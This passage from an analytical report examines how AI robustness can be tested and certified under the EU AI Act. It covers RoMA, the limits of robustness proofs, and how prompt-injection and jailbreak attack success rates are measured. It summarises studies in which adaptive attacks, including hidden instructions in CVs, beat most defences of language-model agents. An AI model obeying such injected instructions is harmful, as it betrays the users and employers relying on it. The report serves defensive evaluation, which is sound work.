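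Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with an exact method on six small artificial networks. The two methods' results agreed to within one percentage point. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, while the exact method took 3 to 62 minutes. On five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the exact method did not finish within 24 hours, so those tests demonstrate RoMA's speed but not its accuracy.

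The same team also tested two versions of BERT that it had trained to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. BERT is a language model with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and it does not hold conversations. When the team replaced words with similar ones, the two versions scored 97.2 and 96.6 per cent, but the scores followed a normal distribution for only 82 and 75 per cent of the sentences. For typing errors, the normality test failed, although RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 points of a complete count.

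Levy and Perl propose that an authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions. The developer would then use RoMA to show that the system's failure probability stays below that limit. The proposal's merits are that the limit would be public and that anyone could repeat the test and refute the certificate. It would also suit Article 9(8) on test thresholds, although the Act lets the provider choose the thresholds.

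The claim about Article 15 is only partly right. Levy and Perl themselves state that the framework does not measure vulnerability to malicious attacks. A RoMA certificate could therefore support a claim under Article 15(4), on errors and faults, but does not meet the requirement in Article 15(5) to withstand attackers. They also concede that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system.

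The precision is also doubtful. Their case study, an automatic braking system for cars, adopts aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. An error of one percentage point, as in the comparison with the exact method, is ten million times larger than one in a billion. The fitted curve cannot provide the missing precision, because a few thousand samples reveal almost nothing about events that rare. Levy and Perl say that the developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, but they don't give the result. A margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence requires about 2.3 × 10^18 images, which would take about 73 million years to test at a thousand images per second. The limit is also a rate per hour, while RoMA measures a rate per altered image, so a regulator would need a way to convert between them.

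The case study describes how certification would proceed but reports no measured failure rate. Levy and Perl leave a full test on a deployed system to future work. If the scores are not normally distributed, they suggest narrowing the range of conditions until the scores are, for example by testing synonyms instead of typing errors. The normality assumption would then hold, but the result would not cover the typing errors that applicants will still make. As it stands, RoMA is a promising way to measure ordinary reliability, but regulators should not accept it as evidence of resistance to attack.

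### Attacks outside the proof

A correct robustness proof can still fail to cover a relevant attack, most obviously because it uses the wrong distance. Suppose an attacker changes every colour value in the 224-by-224 face image by one brightness step. Nobody would notice, yet the L2 distance is about 1.5, well outside the certified radius of 0.64. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) prove the general rule for converting a radius from one distance to another and warn that a mismatch can create false confidence. A rotated or shifted image is also unlikely to fall within a radius certified in the usual distances. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness in attack tests that covered several distances.

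Certificates can use different measures of distance. Cohen and colleagues expected other kinds of noise to give guarantees for other sets of changes, and later work has produced certificates for insertions and deletions in sequences. Choosing another distance helps when the provider knows what the attacker will do. It helps less against spectacles worn to fool face recognition, because any radius large enough to include the attack might also include other people's faces.

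Cullen and colleagues also object that, in a system in use, a wrong answer caused by an attack can receive a valid certificate, because a proof does not show that an answer is right. Certified accuracy avoids this problem in a laboratory because the testers know the right answers. The stadium does not know them, so it cannot treat a large radius as a sign that an image is genuine. An attacker can even use the radius to work out how much he must change an image, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing the radius only to trusted people.

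The proof also usually covers only the model. The stadium system must find a face in the footage before the network can compare it with the database. If the spectacles prevent detection, the face never reaches the certified network. Each offender added to the database is another possible answer, so a radius calculated for last season's list may no longer hold. If the ranking tool could open links in a CV, an applicant could put her instructions on a web page outside the certified input. Proofs about changed inputs also do not address back doors introduced during training or theft of the model.

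Defenders of certification say that a partial guarantee still improves security. Cullen and colleagues accept this but fear "security theater", in which the word "guarantee" leads users to neglect other protections. They base this prediction on reasoning and on experience with privacy guarantees, not on a study of companies that bought certified systems. Defenders also say that the methods are still meant for specialists, who understand the limits. That seems reasonable for a research paper, but it does not hold once a vendor puts the result in a brochure.

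The defenders' case is more convincing where an input consists of a few measurements and the possible changes are known. One problem in the 2026 verification competition, from the aerospace company Collins, concerns networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings. The task is to check whether the estimate stays stable when between 2 and 16 readings are off by 5 to 40 per cent. An engineer can compare those figures with the known errors of the sensors. However, a saboteur who could replace the readings altogether would not have to stay within those limits.

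## Attack testing: what a measured success rate shows

A mathematical proof covers a defined set of input changes, and real attackers often use others. Testers can too, because they may attack the finished product in any way the rules of the test permit. They count how often they succeed, and the resulting percentage depends on who attacked, how many tries they had and what they counted as a success.

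### How a test is built

Testers begin with the threat model, because it defines what the attacker may do. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a fairly precise one for web agents, which are language models that browse and act on web pages for a user. The attacker may alter the pages he controls, but not the user's task, the agent's instructions or the defence. In one variant he cannot query the target agent and must reuse attacks developed against another agent. An applicant who practises on a similar language model and then uploads a single CV is in much the same position.

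The tester next chooses the cases and the attacks to try on them. A case combines a situation with a goal for the attacker, such as getting a particular weak candidate into the top five for a vacancy. The choice of goal can change the result more than the choice of model. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared fixed-target attacks with near-miss attacks, which aim for a wrong result close to the right one. On the same set of agent tasks, fixed-target attacks succeeded against the model GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.8 per cent of first attempts, and near-miss attacks in 13.7 per cent. Within three attempts, the figures were 2.3 and 32.4 per cent. A shortlist with one wrong name looks much like a correct one, so a test that only tries to make the ranking tool print a set phrase would probably understate the danger.

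A person, a simple rule or another language model then has to judge each attempt, and these judges disagree. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model classified 19.6 per cent of attacked runs as compromised, while a rule classified 15.4 per cent that way. One model scored only 3.2 per cent because a cost limit had cut its runs short, not because it was more robust.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what a judge's errors do to the result. If the true success rate is a, the judge recognises a share t of real successes, and it wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes, then the expected measured rate is

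t × a + f × (1 − a)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each. The judge reports 60 per cent for the first system, where it makes more false alarms than misses, and 46 per cent for the second, where it makes more misses than false alarms. False alarms matter most when few attacks succeed. With a true rate of 1 per cent, t at 90 per cent and f at 3 per cent, the measured rate is about 3.9 per cent, and most of the measured successes are false alarms.

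The remaining factors are the number of attempts and the pass mark. Article 9(8) requires the provider to set the pass mark in advance, but a limit of 2 per cent means little until the provider specifies the denominator.

### Success per attempt and per case

The attack success rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The rate per case is the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeds, and it can be much higher when attempts are repeated. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A seller could truthfully report either 1 per cent or 63 per cent for the same product.

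Researchers also confuse the success rate for a single try with the success rate over many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a jailbreak study that reported 89 per cent success for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival, but had given its own method 392 tries at each request and the rival only one. A method with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model, without any jailbreak. When they repeated each request 50 times at a highly random setting, the judge found at least one success for 83 per cent of the requests.

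The figure of 63 per cent assumes that every case is equally easy to break, which is rarely true. Suppose the average chance per attempt is 1 per cent across 100 vacancies. Making 100 tries at each will break about 63 of them if they all have that same chance, but just one if that vacancy breaks on every try and the other 99 never do. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets the chance vary from case to case, estimates that variation from a few attempts per case, and then calculates the success rate for many attempts. This saves money, but because good attackers learn from failed attempts, the method's prediction applies only to those who keep trying the same way.

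*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a case as broken only if every attempt succeeds, whereas the usual rule requires only one success. With three independent attempts, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the usual rule gives a success rate of 87.5 per cent and the strict rule gives 12.5 per cent. The strict rule is useful because an applicant with one try per vacancy wants an attack that works every time. However, a vendor that quoted the strict rate in a sales brochure would make its product look much more robust than the usual rate would.

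### Why a measured rate is a lower bound

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that these testers did not find one with the time and access they had. If each attack's outcome was judged correctly, the measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker within the same threat model could achieve.

A measured success rate does not predict how often attacks will succeed in ordinary use. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. Few real attackers know that much, and the organisers call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is reasonable with respect to the attackers' information but not their skill, because a more skilled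 entrant might have succeeded more often.

Fixed test sets widen the gap between the measured success rate and the rate an attacker could achieve. They contain previously collected attacks, usually chosen because they worked on older systems, and a developer can adjust a defence until all of them fail. An attacker will study which attacks failed against the new defence and change them, as testers do in an adaptive evaluation.

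*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the largest re-evaluation of this kind. It retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated search and a contest with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. Two defences that add reminders to the model's prompt let through as little as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks but over 95 per cent of adapted ones. Contest participants succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

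This is strong evidence that the original tests were misleading. It is weaker evidence of what an attack costs, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power. A single applicant is unlikely to rent a cluster of processors to get an interview, but someone who sold a working text to thousands of applicants might.

Other studies support this. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that an earlier team bypassed all eight of the prompt-injection defences it tested, with success rates above 50 per cent. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one measure that held was an ordinary program that checks the model's answer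 before the user sees it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, such a program needs something definite to look for, and a manipulated result from the ranking tool contains no secret, only names in the wrong order.

### Recent results for language-model agents

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much adapting an attack raises its success rate. They tried prompt injections, most of them from real websites, on seven agents in 1,024 tasks. Some attacks aimed only to change the agent's answer, others to change data in an application. If the original text failed, a language model revised it using the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts per task. The table gives the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded.

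| Agent | Original text | Adapted, answer only | Adapted, data changed | Adapted, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 40.6% | 7.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 81.4% | 28.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 86.0% | 59.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 98.0% | 82.1% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 96.9% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
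| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 97.0% | 91.4% | 95.4% |

Ranking CVs is closest to the answer-only column, where every agent's results are worse. In 284 of the tasks, the attack succeeded against all seven agents, so switching to another model would not have helped in those tasks. The adaptive test left out the newest models in the study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were tested only on the original texts.

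The same study gives a reason not to rely on the claim that a model "recognises" prompt injection. In about 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it as an attack when asked to classify the page.

Two public competitions provide larger numbers for older models. The security company Gray Swan AI ran both, and AI companies whose models were tested sponsored them, though participants saw only anonymous model names. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers then ran 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models. With one attempt per goal, the attacks achieved 20 to 60 per cent of the goals. With ten attempts, they achieved nearly all of the goals on most models.

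In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Most scenarios required the agent's reply to hide the attack from the user. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, in 0.5 per cent of attempts, but they still achieved 13 of the 37 goals. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5 per cent of attempts and achieved every goal. For all the models, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

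### Do repeatable tests at least rank systems correctly?

A defender of fixed tests can accept all this and reply that a buyer mostly wants to know which of two products is weaker. A test may overstate the robustness of both products and still rank them correctly.

Dziemian and colleagues have some evidence for this. The order of the models stayed largely stable throughout their competition, and the main order held when they reran 2,679 of the successful attacks as a fixed set. On that set, attack success rates ranged from 2.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53 per cent for Qwen3 VL 235B. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest model in the competition, which did slightly better than two others on the fixed set. Part of the agreement also comes from how the attacks were selected, because the set includes attacks that had already beaten the models being tested, and more of these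 came from weaker models.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite. GPT-5.5 appeared safer than Claude Sonnet 5 against the original texts, but less safe after the texts were adapted. Kimi K2 fell from a tie for second best to last. However, the original texts succeeded on only 5 of 1,024 tasks for GPT-5.5, 6 for Kimi K2 and 21 for Sonnet 5, so the first ranking was based on very few tasks.

A fixed set of attacks can probably distinguish between products if it includes recent attacks that have beaten good models, but not if almost every product resists all of them. The test can still identify the weakest products, since a product that fails known attacks is weak regardless of its other results. A buyer learns almost nothing from it when choosing between two products that both have attack success rates near zero.

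### Automated suites, experts and competitions

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed automated suite | Low | Known attacks only | High, apart from random variation in the model's answers |
| Automated adaptive search | Moderate, rising with the number of attempts | New variants fitted to the product | Moderate: the program and budget can stay the same, but the attacks will differ |
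| Expert red team | High per day of work | The whole product, including combinations of weaknesses | Low: another team may find something else |
| Public competition | High in total, low per successful attack | Widest range of ideas, with uneven effort | Low, but the organisers can turn the attacks into a fixed suite |

The prize money was $171,800 in the first competition and $40,000 in the second, or about $3 and $5 per successful attack, before staff and computing costs. A small software company could hardly attract hundreds of skilled attackers to a CV tool, and it would need fictitious applicants for the tests. Nasr and colleagues think people are still the best source of attacks tailored to a defence, but note that large-scale human testing is expensive and that testers vary in skill.

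The methods work best in combination. People find new attacks, automated search produces variants of them, and the suite is used to check that an update has not reopened an old weakness. Publishing the suite makes it an unreliable test, because developers will tune their systems to it. The organisers of the first competition planned to keep their leaderboard private for that reason.

### From the Act's requirements to test methods

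No official list of suitable tests exists, but researchers have tried to supply one. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, December 2025) divides the Act's duties into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements and matches them with 66 verification activities. It lists four activities for ordinary resilience and reliability, such as stress testing and checks for changes in the data, but only one, red teaming, for "robustness to attacks". For that activity, the assessor examines whether adversarial testing takes place. The mapping specifies no threat model, number of attempts or pass mark.

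Buscemi and colleagues tried their mapping on one real system, an AI detector of cyberattacks on vehicles at the Swedish manufacturer Scania. The entry on attacks says that the detector was tested with synthetic attacks, but gives no success rate. The exercise therefore showed that someone can fill in the mapping for a real product, but not that a completed mapping distinguishes a secure product from an insecure one. Buscemi and colleagues sensibly intend the mapping as a common structure for others to extend, but as it stands an assessor could tick the attack entry after a weak test with old attacks.

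Talluri's Auto-ART, from April 2026, combines a review of nine sources on robustness testing with an open-source tool. The review shows that researchers working on image models went through the same cycle years earlier. In 2020, one team retested more than 50 defended models with stronger attacks and found lower robustness in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. The review also found that the sources contradict one another on whether a fixed set of attacks is reliable, since new attacks can reverse a ranking.

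The tool offers more than 50 attacks and a quick screening step. Talluri tested it on ten classifiers of small images. Screening took about 12 seconds of processor time per model, against 360 for the standard set of attacks, and put about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order (an agreement of 0.82, where 1 means an identical order). However, Talluri set the screening thresholds on the same ten models, so the agreement may be lower on other models. The gap of 23.5 points needs a correction. In the detailed results, it is the difference between the worst case and the usual score under one distance, while the average and the worst case differ by 11.2 points.

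Auto-ART also generates a report that links its results to Article 15. It has modules for attacks on language models, but the published experiments did not test any language model. An Auto-ART report on the ranking tool would look official, but there is little evidence that the method works for such a product.

### Testing the CV-ranking tool

The software company could start with 200 vacancies and invented applicants, and choose for each vacancy one weak candidate who should rank well outside the top five. It would prepare two versions of that candidate's CV, identical except for the attack, much as Chen and colleagues paired their web pages. The language model may score the same CV differently from one run to the next, so the company should run the clean version several times to avoid counting a lucky ranking as a successful attack. A few lines of code can compare the ranks, so this test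 does not need a language model as judge.

The clean CVs also show how often a defence wrongly flags honest applicants. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, used as a detector, wrongly flagged about one in seven harmless web pages. That error rate would be too high for an employer to reject every CV the detector flagged.

The attack should have two stages. On half of the vacancies, testers who know how the tool works would make up to 100 adaptive attempts each. The company would report the share of vacancies that withstand 1, 10 and 100 attempts, a measure that *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses for AI agents. In that study, the safety filters around Google's Gemini models were off, which makes sense for comparing models. The software company should leave its filters on because it is selling the whole product.

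The testers would then try the most successful text once on each of the other 100 vacancies. This test is closer to what an employer faces, because an applicant has one try per vacancy but can copy a text that somebody else has perfected. Such copying is realistic, since Dziemian and colleagues found one family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models.

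The company can run the fixed suite at every update because it needs few resources. It should run the two-stage test before the first sale and again whenever it changes the language model, its instructions or the way the tool reads files. Repeating the test yearly seems wise even if nothing has changed, because attackers improve. The draft cybersecurity standard's clause on "life cycle triggers" may eventually determine when to test.

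Suppose the pass mark is 2 per cent. If the copied text lifts the weak candidate into the top five for 30 of the 100 vacancies, the tool has clearly failed. If it works for 2, the company still cannot claim a pass with much confidence, because the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. Even with no successes, the company would need to test about 150 vacancies to bring the upper limit below 2 per cent, and that limit would apply only to that text. The company should also run the text on a version of the tool with the defences switched off. If the attack fails there too, the test was too weak to show whether the defences work.

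## Certificates sold to buyers, and how far their issuers can be trusted

An employer that wants to buy the ranking tool will rarely see the results of a two-stage attack test, and the seller is more likely to show a badge or a certificate. Certificates differ mainly in whether the assessor examined the seller's organisation, its development process, one product or a single test run. The main schemes are all voluntary, and none of their certificates gives a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

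| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who issues the certificate | Attack testing | Validity | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | A certification body | No set test; any testing is up to the company | Three years, with yearly audits | Usually the certificate and its scope |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Management system plus AI controls | A certification body or auditor | The provider tests; the auditor checks the records | Depends on the underlying audit | Entry in a public registry |
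| HITRUST AI security | Security controls around a deployed AI system | HITRUST | Compulsory at least yearly; the provider arranges it | One or two years | What the holder chooses to share |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent and the controls around it | AIUC | At least every three months, by AIUC | One year | A trustmark; access to test records is restricted |

### Certificates for an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. A company that follows it assigns responsibility for its AI, assesses the risks, chooses controls and reviews whether they work. A certification body audits these arrangements. According to Sprinto's *Certification Frequency*, the certificate is typically valid for three years, provided the company passes a surveillance audit every year.

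The auditor examines how the company manages attacks, not how well its model resists them. Suppose the software company's procedure requires it to test its tool before each release against instructions hidden in text, and 30 per cent of these attacks succeed. A manager records the risk and accepts it because customers are waiting. If the company's own risk criteria allow that decision, the company has followed its management system and can keep its certificate while selling the tool.

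Buyers can misread even a careful company's certificate. Anthropic announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. In a later public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers achieved 13 of 37 goals against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest. The certificate covered the company's management of AI, so it was not misleading, but a buyer would have been wrong to take it as evidence of a robust model.

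A management-system certificate does have some value against attackers, because a company with working procedures is more likely to notice new attacks and respond. Jacobs and colleagues gave this reason in favour of quality-system audits in product law.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry organisation, builds on such certificates in its STAR for AI programme. At Level 1, a provider answers a questionnaire about a catalogue of controls, which has 247 control objectives and 320 questions according to Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*. If the answers pass an automated check, the provider also gets a "Valid-AI-ted" badge. No third party audits anything at this level, yet the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* calls the result a "Level 1 certification". A buyer who sees the STAR for AI name should first check the level.

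Level 2 requires an independent assessment that extends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security, or a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a service company's controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to ensure that models undergo adversarial testing and that the provider fixes any problems found and holds regular red-team exercises. The auditor reads the test records but does not attack the model. The guidelines for these controls set no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

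The Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026) requires the auditor who carried out the certification audit to submit the Level 2 certificate to the registry. This makes false entries harder because sellers can't upload certificates they made themselves, but it doesn't make lenient audits stricter.

### Certificates for a development process

The French national metrology laboratory, LNE, has offered a certificate for AI processes since 2021. It covers how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI systems. The assessor examines the steps that produce a model, so the certificate is more closely tied to the product than a management-system audit is. But two models from the same certified process can differ greatly in how they respond to an attack, for instance if the company builds one of them from a public model that attackers can download.

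German buyers often look for a TÜV mark. Several separate companies, including TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, use that name and sell many kinds of assessment, such as ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The mark shows that one of these companies did an assessment, but not what it assessed. The software company could truthfully call its ranking tool business "TÜV-certified" when the certificate covers only its management system.

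ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard published in early 2026, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to retirement. It grew out of a British code of practice, which requires developers to test the security of their models and systems before release and recommends independent testers. The standard is neither a certification scheme nor a harmonised standard under the AI Act. A seller that claims conformity may have assessed itself, so a buyer needs to ask who did the assessment and whether that body is accredited for this standard.

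### Certificates for the controls around a system

HITRUST, an American certification company best known in health care, certifies the security of AI systems that are already deployed. The company that provides the system can apply, but its customers cannot. In HITRUST's example, an online job board whose staff upload CVs to a chatbot by hand does not qualify, because it runs no AI system of its own. The software company behind the ranking tool would qualify, because its product calls the language model directly.

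HITRUST's AI certificate has up to 44 requirements specific to AI and covers 13 threats, including prompt injection, adversarial examples and poisoning. The provider must also pass one of HITRUST's general security assessments, and the AI certificate is valid for as long as that assessment, which is one or two years. For a two-year certificate, the provider must complete an interim assessment by the first anniversary.

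HITRUST requires the provider to carry out security assessments that consider AI-specific threats before it deploys a new model, before it significantly changes the supporting infrastructure, and at least once a year. Red teaming is one suitable kind of assessment but is not required. The assessor then samples the resulting reports to confirm that the assessments took place and that the provider dealt with the risks. If the software company changed its language model in April, it would need a new assessment before release and could not wait for the annual one.

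To pass, a provider must average 62 or 83 out of 100 across the AI requirements, depending on the version of the assessment (HITRUST, 2024). A provider with full marks on 43 requirements and zero for attack testing would average about 98. HITRUST also identifies gaps and can require corrective action plans, so it would probably notice the zero. But the certificate alone does not show that the provider scored well on attack testing, the requirement that matters most here, so a buyer should ask for that score.

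### A certificate for one AI agent

AIUC-1 comes closest to a certificate for the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors to build what Fortune (2025) describes as insurance, audit and certification infrastructure for AI agents. The AIUC-1 standard has 51 requirements, on topics such as data leaks, false statements, unsafe use of tools and attacks.

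According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, external auditors assess the seller's controls, and AIUC tests the agent repeatedly and issues the certificate after reviewing the material. The auditors' own pages confirm this division. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers only the audit of operational controls, and in Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* the auditor's report goes to AIUC for the final step.

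B001, the requirement on attacks, makes an adversarial testing programme mandatory. Its recommended controls include testing at least quarterly with prompt injections, jailbreaks and simulated malicious tool calls. Several other requirements, such as the one on harmful outputs, make testing by third-party experts every three months mandatory. Quarterly testing seems to be compulsory in practice, since Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* describes technical tests at least every three months as a condition of keeping the 12-month certificate.

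That is more frequent than in any of the other schemes, and someone other than the seller carries out the attacks. But B001 sets no maximum attack success rate. It calls for the seller to assign someone to fix each weakness by a deadline based on severity, and to restrict access to the test records. Restricting access is sensible because a published list of working attacks would help attackers, but it also means buyers can't use the trustmark to compare two certified products.

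Companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry can add the AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries. The *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), for a company that sells sales-coaching software, describes AIUC-1 as quarterly red teaming combined with annual reviews of operational, legal and technical controls. Such an entry can help a buyer confirm that a certificate exists, but the buyer still needs the certificate's scope and the latest results.

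The scope matters because the seller has much freedom to choose it. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. AIUC has since proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, under which an agent selects and carries out actions towards a goal with some autonomy. The ranking tool hardly fits this definition because it only scores CVs. The software company might instead certify an assistant that schedules interviews and show the trustmark on a website that sells both products.

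In its response, AIUC declares a commercial interest in third-party assurance. It also warns that certificates should never replace a buyer's own judgement, and that relying on a few assessors or test methods can itself create false confidence.

### Reports on a single test run

A test report covers one version of a product, tested against one set of attacks on particular dates. A specialist laboratory can write it after weeks of work, or software can generate it in minutes. Talluri's Auto-ART, for example, can run in a developer's build process each time the code changes.

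Such a report has no expiry date. Its results remain true of the version tested but may not describe the product the buyer receives. Still, it is the only one of these documents that normally contains an attack success rate. For a buyer worried about hidden instructions, a recent, detailed report from a competent tester is more useful than a three-year management system certificate.

### What accreditation adds

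An accreditation body checks whether a certifier, laboratory or inspector is competent and impartial for a stated type of work. Each kind of work has its own international standard.

| Standard | Work it covers | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Auditing and certifying management systems | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifying products, processes and services | A certificate for a product that meets a stated standard |
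| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration in a laboratory | A test report with measured results |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection, partly by professional judgement | A report on the condition of an item when the inspector saw it |

A body accredited under ISO/IEC 17021-1 has shown that it can audit an organisation, but not that anyone on its staff can attack a language model. ISO/IEC 17025 is the right standard for a laboratory, but it accredits the laboratory only for listed test methods. If those methods cover only electrical safety, the accreditation doesn't make the laboratory's report on prompt injection more trustworthy.

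ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifiers of AI management systems. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation body, NABCB, covers both standards. A certifier needs a legally enforceable agreement with each client that covers all the sites in the scope, and must itself remain responsible for every decision to grant, refuse or suspend a certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) adds conditions for STAR audits.

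AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, so, as Zeltser observes, the framework rests on AIUC's own authority, without backing from an outside accreditation body. HITRUST likewise describes itself as both a certification body and an accreditor of assessors. BSI's AIUC page mentions its accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, Dutch and British bodies. These are evidence that BSI is a serious auditor, but they do not cover AIUC-1.

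Outside accreditation would probably require AIUC to change its process. *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes that process from the viewpoint of Schellman, an auditor for the scheme: AIUC's team identifies gaps with the client, helps close them by updating policies and technical measures, and then tests the result. ISO/IEC 17065 forbids certification bodies from consulting for their clients, because a body that helped design a defence has a reason to find that it works. In Sensiba's account, the auditor does more of the work on the gaps, which shifts this conflict of interest towards the auditor.

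Certifiers pay the bodies that accredit them, which creates a conflict of interest, and those bodies see only a sample of the certifiers' work. In the EU, this conflict is smaller than the one certifiers have, because each member state has a single accreditation body, which may not operate for profit or compete with those of other member states.

### An emotion-recognition system certified by its developers

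Sellers can also use a published catalogue to assess themselves. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) did this in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, using a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The system they assessed was part of an art installation that reads a visitor's face through a webcam and changes the film according to the emotion it detects. They first rebuilt the original network, because its developers no longer maintained it.

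The rebuilt network sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with an accuracy of about 54 per cent, but closer testing showed that it barely favoured one answer over the others on any face. Its average confidence was only about 27 per cent, when pure guessing among four answers would give 25. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four answers.

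Autischer and colleagues then improved the network and its training data. Accuracy rose to 68 per cent, above a minimum of 60 per cent, and confidence rose to 79 per cent. They also measured accuracy by sex, ethnicity and age. The largest gap between ethnic groups was about 8 percentage points, which they considered acceptable. For people aged 70 or over, accuracy was only 46 per cent. They documented this as a known limitation, because they found no more training data and older people were not the installation's main audience. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

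The exercise is good evidence that technical tests find faults that documents miss, but weaker evidence that the final system is reliable. If 79 per cent is the network's average confidence over the test images, it is now overconfident by about 10 points, which is a different fault from indecision. Accuracy on blurred images fell to 55 per cent, below the general minimum, and the developers accepted this because they expected to control blur on site. An independent assessor might also have accepted both points, but would have had less reason to.

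The assessment included no attacks, such as attempts to fool the camera. The team had time to examine only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, and it left out safety and security. It tested the network with poor light, image noise and simulated head coverings, which are relevant to ordinary robustness under Article 15(4).

Autischer and colleagues state that self-certification with the catalogue does not replace the conformity assessment that the Act requires, or provide the additional validation of an independent third party. They add that the catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and that ISO/IEC 42001 does not amount to compliance with the Act either. They recommend the catalogue as preparation, and it seems well suited to that, since working through it led them to fix defects.

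### Why seller-paid certifiers might go easy

A third-party certificate is less trustworthy if the certifier depends on the seller for income. Competition will gradually make certificates easier to get if four conditions hold. First, sellers choose and pay their certifiers, and prefer ones that are quick and likely to pass them. Second, certifiers want repeat business, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Third, buyers cannot tell a strict certificate from a lax one, so leniency does not damage the certifier's reputation. Fourth, nobody else penalizes lenient certifiers enough to outweigh the fees they earn.

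Sellers do largely choose and pay their certifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to the same arrangement in proposals for governments to license private bodies that compete to certify AI developers. Under AIUC-1, sellers choose the auditor but not the tester, so they cannot seek a lenient attack team within the scheme, though they can still choose another scheme.

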